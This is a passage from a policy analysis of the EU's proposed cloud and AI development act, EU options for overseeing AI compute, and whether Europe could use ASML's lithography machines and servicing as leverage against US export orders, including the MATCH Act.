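Whether that counts as preventing disruption would depend on the auditor, and the Commission's text supports either answer. In the preamble, the Commission dismisses the "sovereign" versions that cloud companies already sell, because they "do not address the core sovereignty issues". But these versions could still meet the criteria for level 2, as Irion also concludes. Amazon's cloud would therefore probably reach level 2 if Amazon can document the cloud's technical separation and auditors don't demand immunity from American law.

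Amazon's cloud couldn't reach level 3, however well it was built, because technical measures can't change who owns it. A European-owned cloud that runs American software could get further. S3NS, a French company controlled by Thales, runs Google's cloud software and could apply for level 3 if European staff provided the support and it had a plan for replacing the software. S3NS would fail at level 4 because Google decides how the software develops.

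### The exception for associated countries

Article 18 would let the Commission open level 3 to companies from a particular foreign country (the annex cites Article 19, evidently by mistake). The country would have to protect personal data adequately and give European cloud companies equal access to its market and public contracts. It must not have laws that could force a cloud company to hand over data in conflict with EU rules, interrupt a service or withhold state-of-the-art technology.

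The United States doesn't meet these conditions, because the export order on Fable 5 withheld state-of-the-art technology. Japan, Switzerland and Britain are more likely candidates, and the European Commission discussed its plans with all three. But they have sanctions laws too, and the Commission would accept those laws only where the specific measures are also legitimate under EU or national law. Under a strict reading, the condition would exclude any country that might sanction someone the EU hasn't sanctioned.

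The Commission would decide whether to grant a country association after consulting a committee of national officials, and could later reverse its decision. That makes association an obvious request for a foreign government to make in trade talks. Washington has already offered lower steel tariffs in return for changes to European digital rules. Irion recommends a public consultation and a published assessment of how the country meets each condition, which would make it harder to grant the status as a favour.

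### Discrimination, fragmentation and the status quo

According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), several European organisations support the proposal, while critics, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory. That criticism is fair for levels 3 and 4, where an American company would lose a contract because of its nationality even if its security were better. ICLE's *Europe's Sovereignty Stack* praises the faster permits but argues that these levels wrongly equate sovereignty with insulation from foreign law, owners and supply chains, which isn't realistically available for the services Europe most needs.

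The Commission can answer that foreign ownership is itself the source of the risk. Trade law also explains why the Commission confines the strict levels to "public order". A World Trade Organization agreement requires the EU to open many public contracts to foreign bidders but allows exceptions to protect public order and safety. Irion wants to drop the public-order condition, or at least define it broadly, to protect more services, but dropping it would weaken the EU's best defence if the United States brought a complaint.

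A further objection is that 27 governments could apply the law in 27 ways. Estonia might require level 3 for tax records while a neighbour settles for level 1, and a cloud company would have to follow both lists. The result would be uneven, but probably less so than today, when governments write their own rules for sovereign clouds. Under the proposal, one recognition would count in all member states. The Commission would also set the assessment method and could overrule a government that chose an unsuitable level.

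The more serious doubt is whether the rules would change much. Irion expects them to preserve the status quo, and a rough calculation supports her. Suppose public bodies buy a fifth of all cloud services in Europe and 30 percent of those purchases need level 2 or higher. If European providers won all these contracts, their market share would rise by at most 6 points, from 15 to 21 percent. If Amazon and Microsoft can sell at level 2, the gain will be much smaller. The Commission hopes that banks and energy companies will copy the public sector's requirements. It also wants buyers of innovative cloud and AI services to give credit for European technology, but it suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120 and rules out making this credit decisive.

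Parliament and the Council could still change the proposal. Parliament's research service listed the proposal on 18 November as legislation in progress, and neither institution is known to have adopted a negotiating position. Members of the European Parliament want the law to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). In December 2025 the Council asked for common criteria for sovereign clouds, so the dispute there is likely to be about how strict the criteria should be.

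If the law entered into force in July 2027, governments would have to finish their first assessments by July 2028, and the last public bodies would have until about the middle of 2029 to switch cloud services. The deadlines are still somewhat inconsistent, because governments would have to designate acceleration zones after six months, but the law as a whole would apply only after a year.

### Supplying computing power and overseeing it

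The proposal covers who supplies computing power and under whose law, but it doesn't regulate what customers train. A company could use a level 4 cloud in an acceleration zone for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, and neither the cloud operator nor the data centre operator would have to report it to anyone. The company itself would still have to notify the Commission under the AI Act. But the Act places its duties for models on model providers, and the Commission's formal requests for information under Article 91 also go to them. The Commission therefore can't use that article to check a model provider's figures against a data centre's records.

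Article 15 of the proposal sounds like a remedy, because it would have the Commission monitor computing capacity in the EU. Its purpose is to find regions with too few data centres, however, and it contains no duty for operators to report their chips or customers. To oversee AI through computing power, the EU would need to know where the large clusters of chips are, who rents them and when someone uses them for a very large training run, and it would need a way to check the answers. European law has parts of this:

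| Instrument | What EU law has | What is missing or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of large clusters | Yearly energy reports by data centres | Number and type of AI chips |
| Customer checks | Bans on serving people and companies under EU sanctions | Identity checks for anyone renting large amounts of computing power |
| Reports of large training runs | Notification by the model's provider | A separate report by the cloud or data centre |
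| Verification | Power to question providers and evaluate models | Access to operators' records; technical proof of what chips have run |

The energy reports are the best starting point. Since 2024 the Energy Efficiency Directive has required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their size, electricity and water use, and reuse of waste heat, among other things. The proposal would have governments use these indicators when setting sustainability requirements in acceleration zones.

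Practically every European data centre that could train a systemic-risk model in a useful time already has to file a report, because the reporting threshold is only 500 kilowatts. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.4 kilowatts, so 500 kilowatts can supply roughly 360 of them. At 40 percent of their peak speed, they would need more than two years to perform 10^25 FLOP, and newer chips would need a little over a year. Regulators can't tell from electricity use alone whether a site trains models or streams films, but adding the number and type of AI chips to the form would turn the energy database into a rough register of clusters.

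In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed bank-style checks that would have required American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help in cyberattacks. The department hadn't finalised the rule when the administration changed a year later. Without such checks, a developer could rent chips through several shell companies and keep each contract small. To detect this, a provider would have to find out who ultimately controls its customers, which is also the hardest part of customer checks for banks.

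Cloud providers can base training reports on their billing records, but these don't show how heavily the chips were used or for what. Providers can therefore calculate only an upper limit on the computing used, by assuming the chips ran at peak speed. If the chips ran at half that speed, the estimate would be twice the true figure. The AI Office could still use it to decide whom to ask for details. A US presidential order of October 2023 went further, requiring American companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and the largest clusters, those capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

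Verification is the least developed part. An official could compare the provider's notification with the cloud bill and the site's electricity use, and a large gap would justify an inspection. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a stricter method in 2023. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they were training, and an inspector would later repeat short stretches of the training to check the fingerprints against the developer's account. No government requires this, and it would need secure chips and the cooperation of their manufacturers. The European Commission mentions "verifiable compute" once in the proposal, as something to explore so that companies can use AI in sensitive settings.

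A European register would miss most frontier training, which takes place in the United States. It would be more useful for models that run in Europe, because American developers serve many European customers from data centres there. The Commission could fine a provider that ignored an order to withdraw a dangerous model, but the AI Act's chapter on models gives it no power to make a cloud company in Frankfurt stop running the model. With a register and that power, the Commission would know which companies to contact and could act even against a provider with no assets in Europe.

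Operators would object that chip numbers and customer lists are trade secrets. That is a good reason to keep the data confidential and set a high threshold, but not to withhold the data from the AI Office. A shortage of staff may be a bigger obstacle. The Commission plans 25 posts for the whole Act, 15 of them for people it already employs, and none of its planned tasks includes watching for training runs. Parliament and the Council could start with the count of AI chips, which needs few people, and add reports of training runs once the AI Office can use them.

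### Would it have prevented a shut-off?

The American export order cut off Fable 5 nine days after the Commission presented its package. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* rightly describes the suspension as a demonstration of the dependency that European policymakers had warned about. The proposal wouldn't have prevented it, however, because the Commission's definition of a cloud service includes remote access to an AI system but excludes the system itself and the model inside it. A ministry that used Fable 5 through a level 4 cloud could have met all the new rules and still lost the model that day.

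The proposal would help more if Washington ordered American companies to stop serving a European court. At level 1, nothing would prevent the cloud company from obeying. At level 2, the court could rely on measures that an auditor had approved, but the American parent would risk penalties at home for as long as the service continued. A European-owned cloud at level 3 could keep serving the court, but it would have to keep any American subsidiary separate so that Washington couldn't use it to put pressure on the parent. If the cloud ran on American software, it might also lose updates and have to carry out its migration plan. A level 4 cloud would avoid that problem, but no level protects against a ban on new chips.

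This protection has gaps even for the public sector. A public body may buy a cloud service that lacks the required level if no suitable one exists, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or if the cost would be disproportionate. Private hospitals, banks and power companies may assess their own risks but don't have to, although the Commission could later make this compulsory for the most critical sectors.

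Lawmakers could better prepare public bodies for another order like the one in June by extending the proposal's migration plan to AI models. A public body that bought an AI service would then need a tested replacement, such as an open-weight model already installed on the same cloud. On 12 June, its staff would have switched to a weaker model within hours. A European law can do little more than this against an order to an American company.

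## ASML and the machines that make AI chips

American developers train their models on chips that nobody can make without lithography machines from ASML, a company in the Dutch town of Veldhoven. If Washington cut Europeans off from American models again, Europe might be able to bargain by threatening to withhold the machines or their maintenance. A credible threat would give Europe some influence over frontier AI, even without a frontier developer of its own.

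### Why AI chips need extreme ultraviolet light

A chip maker builds a processor layer by layer on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemicals then carve that pattern into the material below. Finer patterns let the chip maker fit more transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, on each chip. The finest detail a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

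d = k × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the factory's process and is rarely much below 0.3. ASML's best older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. They send it through a film of water, a technique called immersion, which raises NA to 1.35, so they can print details of 0.3 × 193 / 1.35 = 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With an NA of 0.33, it prints details of about 12 nanometres.

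Factories can print finer details with DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns. The Chinese company SMIC has made AI chips for Huawei this way. But every extra exposure takes time, and a small misalignment can ruin a chip, so the factory gets fewer working chips for its money. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's AI chips, uses EUV for the finest layers of those chips.

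EUV light is hard to produce. Inside the machine, a generator fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. A laser hits each droplet twice, first to flatten it and then to heat it until it gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects at most about 70 percent of the light, so after eleven reflections at most about 2 percent is left to expose the wafer.

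### One manufacturer and its suppliers

American national laboratories did much of the early research on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in the 1990s, funded by a group of companies led by Intel. The US government let ASML join the group in 1999 but not its Japanese competitor Nikon. Intel, Samsung and TSMC depended so heavily on ASML's success that in 2012 they bought shares in the company and promised about €1.4 billion for its research. Chip makers began mass production with EUV only around 2019, and by then Nikon and Canon had given up on it.

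A competitor would have to repeat two decades of work and find equally good suppliers, which China is trying to do. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

ASML designs and assembles the machines but buys most of the parts:

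| Stage | Main companies | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors | Zeiss | Germany |
| Laser that heats the tin | Trumpf | Germany |
| EUV light source | Cymer, part of ASML since 2013 | San Diego, United States |
| Complete machine | ASML | Netherlands |
| AI processors | TSMC | Mostly Taiwan |
| Memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Mostly South Korea |
| Data centres for frontier AI | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others | Mostly the United States |

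A wafer spends three to four months in the factory. Packaging the chips, adding memory, testing them and building servers take several more weeks or months. Europe does little of this later work. Intel runs the only factory in the EU that uses EUV for mass production, in Leixlip in Ireland, and TSMC's planned factory in Dresden will make older kinds of chips for cars and industry. If ASML stopped supplying the rest of the world now, Europe would still have no manufacturer to make AI chips with its machines.

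### Who grants the licences

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation covers civilian goods that also have military uses. Companies need a licence to export goods on its common list from the EU. The government of the country where the exporter is based decides whether to grant the licence, which for ASML is the Dutch government. A member state can also add goods to a national list for reasons of public security. It must inform the Commission, and other member states may then apply the same control.

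The Commission can update the common list and help governments coordinate, but it can't grant, refuse or revoke a licence. Germany decides whether Zeiss and Trumpf can export outside the EU, but has little say over what they deliver to ASML in Veldhoven, because most listed goods move freely within the Union. One Dutch minister therefore has the main say over exports of the most valuable technology in Europe's AI supply chain.

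### Restrictions on China since 2019

The Dutch government licensed the export of an EUV machine to China in 2018. American officials lobbied against the export, and the government didn't renew the licence when it expired in 2019. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to a Chinese customer.

In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of advanced chip-making equipment to China and pressed the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. From September 2023, ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its more advanced immersion DUV machines. A year later the Dutch government extended the requirement to two older models. Until then, the United States had itself been licensing exports of those models to certain Chinese factories. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that American officials tightened the chip controls every year from 2022 to December 2024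 but have made no substantive change since.

According to TrendForce, the Netherlands bars EUV exports to China and requires licences for certain advanced immersion machines. Japan has controlled 23 categories of chip-making equipment since July 2023. These restrictions show that controlling lithography exports can slow a rival's production of AI chips. But the Dutch acted mostly at Washington's request and with its support, so their restrictions are little evidence of what Europe could do against Washington.

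### The bill in Congress

In 2026 members of Congress from both parties decided existing controls were too weak. The MATCH Act was introduced in the House on 2 April, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. The original version would have banned sales of immersion DUV machines anywhere in China. It also targeted all factories of five Chinese companies, including Huawei and SMIC, according to the Office of Rep. Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Considers Softening Proposed China Chip Tool Bill* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that lawmakers then softened the bill but kept a nationwide restriction on ASML's immersion machines.

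The committee's text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would give American officials 90 days to list the machines that China can't make in comparable quality and volume, and the Chinese factories that matter most. Allies would have 240 days from enactment to adopt controls with the same practical effect. The original bill gave them 150 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The Commerce Department could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally was already taking concrete steps.

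After that, the United States would apply its own controls to machines from any ally that hadn't complied. It could claim authority over a foreign machine with "more than zero percent" controlled American content. ASML would need a licence to service equipment in the listed factories, including for repairs, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. Existing factories in China owned by non-Chinese companies would be exempt from some of these rules. The law would expire after five years. If President Trump signed it on 20 December 2026 with these terms, the allies' deadline would be 17 August 2027.

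Lawmakers moved in July to attach the bill and two others on chip exports to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Beijing denounced the move (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027.

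That same day, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill. It includes the MATCH Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post and Bloomberg. As of 9 December, both chambers still had to vote on the bill.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. His government had already called the US bill's reach unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. He has worked against the bill with the Commission, Germany and France. If it becomes law, he plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and to ask Washington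 not to enforce it, according to Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, an article in Chinese state media that cites Reuters. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has said that allies should consult each other to agree on export restrictions.

The bill could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML could probably bear the loss, since Quell reports that the company made €5 billion in profit in the third quarter alone and expects China to account for only about 20 percent of this year's sales. The Dutch government has more to lose, because even if it kept its formal authority over licences by copying the American rules, Congress would in effect decide what ASML may sell.

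### Does ASML give Europe a lever?

ASML may give the EU leverage over chip makers because they can't buy an EUV machine from anyone else and can't run one for long without the company's help. ASML engineers work in customers' factories, where they replace worn parts, clean mirrors and recalibrate the optics. A threat to withhold this service would therefore affect machines sold years ago, whereas a ban on new sales would affect only future factories. The US Congress evidently considers the service important, since it is trying to cut Chinese factories off from it.

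But the United States has power over ASML too. It could ban the San Diego factory from shipping light sources and spare parts, and ASML could not then finish its EUV machines. ASML's engineers in Arizona and Oregon work under American law, so Washington could try to order them to keep servicing machines there. Replacing the American parts would take years, and the replacements would have to work with German mirrors and lasers that engineers have spent decades matching to the current light source.

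Europe would also struggle to direct the threat at the United States. Most factories that make AI chips for American developers are in Taiwan and South Korea. If ASML withheld service only from factories in the United States, it would hurt Intel and TSMC's Arizona plant but leave most of Nvidia's supply intact. If it withheld service in Taiwan, it would harm a friendly democracy and ASML's largest customer over a decision neither had made. European buyers of AI chips, including the planned gigafactories, would also wait longer for their orders.

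In 2025 a decision by the Dutch government alone exposed much of the European car industry to China's response. That September the government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker in Nijmegen, because it feared that the owner would move technology and production out of Europe. China stopped exports of Nexperia's chips from the company's Chinese factories, and within weeks carmakers in several countries were short of simple parts. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

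### A threat to stop servicing the machines

Suppose the Commission fines an American AI developer in early 2027. On 1 March Washington orders all American developers to stop serving Europeans until the Commission withdraws the fine. European governments threaten to stop ASML from servicing the machines that make AI chips.

The quickest way would be a Dutch order. The cabinet would have to agree, and parliament would demand a debate. The Netherlands relies on the United States for its F-35 fighter jets and much of its intelligence, so the cabinet would first want firm promises of support from Germany, France and the Commission. The cabinet would also need new national rules, because a standing EU-wide authorisation covers most dual-use exports to the United States, and the dual-use regulation controls repair work by engineers abroad only in limited cases, mainly connected with weapons. A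 government in a hurry might manage this in a month.

Alternatively, the EU could use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law against foreign governments that use trade to force a policy change. The Commission normally has up to four months to investigate. The Council then decides, usually within eight to ten weeks, whether the other government is using coercion. This requires a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The Commission must also try to negotiate, and national governments vote again on the countermeasures. Completing all these steps in six months would be fast. The instrument fits this scenario because Washington wants the fine withdrawn. It would have been much less suited to the June export order on Anthropic's models, which had a security reason and made no demand on the EU.

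Outsiders don't know how long an EUV machine runs well without service. If spare parts already in the factories last three months, and a new wafer takes six months to become part of a working server, the dates look like this:

| Event | Dutch order | Anti-Coercion Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Europeans lose American models | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| ASML stops servicing | 1 April 2027 | 1 September 2027 |
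| Chip factories produce less | 1 July 2027 | 1 December 2027 |
| Fewer new chips reach data centres | 1 January 2028 | 1 June 2028 |

Europeans would therefore be without American models for ten to fifteen months before American developers began receiving fewer new chips. Even then, the developers would keep the computing power they had when the dispute began and would add to it more slowly.

ASML might be able to act faster. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the company could remotely disable TSMC's machines if China invaded Taiwan. But if ASML did this to a customer that had done nothing wrong, every chip maker would have a reason to fund a competitor, and the US government would surely help.

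The threat could also work before any machine broke down. Investors would sell shares in Nvidia and TSMC as soon as they took it seriously, and both companies would lobby the White House to back down. This is the best argument for keeping the option open. But investors currently have little reason to believe that the Dutch cabinet would risk ASML, the country's most important company, and its supply of American parts to defend a decision made in Brussels.

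The dependence is more useful in ordinary negotiations, where each side can offer the other something. The Netherlands and the Commission could promise reliable service for factories that supply American developers. In return, they could ask for advance notice of any order cutting off access to models, and for a transition period for hospitals and public services. Washington might well refuse, but asking would do far less damage than making a threat. The EU could make the same offer when it negotiates over the MATCH Act.

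### What the Chips Act 2.0 would change

The Commission proposed the Chips Act 2.0 on 3 June 2026, the same day as its cloud law, and Parliament's industry committee is handling the proposal. The EU makes less than 10 percent of the world's chips, according to European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026). The first Chips Act, from 2023, focused on building factories and did too little for chip design, packaging, materials and demand. The new act is meant to correct this and to take account of AI chips, which analysts expect to make up more than 70 percent of the semiconductor market by 2030.

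None of these aims concerns export licences, which the dual-use regulation covers, so the Chips Act 2.0 is unlikely to give the Commission a say over ASML's exports. To get one, the Commission would have to persuade national governments to change that regulation, and they have long treated licensing as part of their own security policy.

The proposal could still improve Europe's position indirectly. European Parliament Research's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) lists strategic projects, public purchases of innovative technology and supply-chain intelligence (better information about who depends on whom). The Commission could use that intelligence to find out which parts of an EUV machine come only from the United States and how many months of spares ASML holds. It could then support European suppliers for the most critical of those parts. Developing a second supplier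 for the light source would probably take a decade, but doing so for smaller components, such as sensors and power supplies, might take only a few years.
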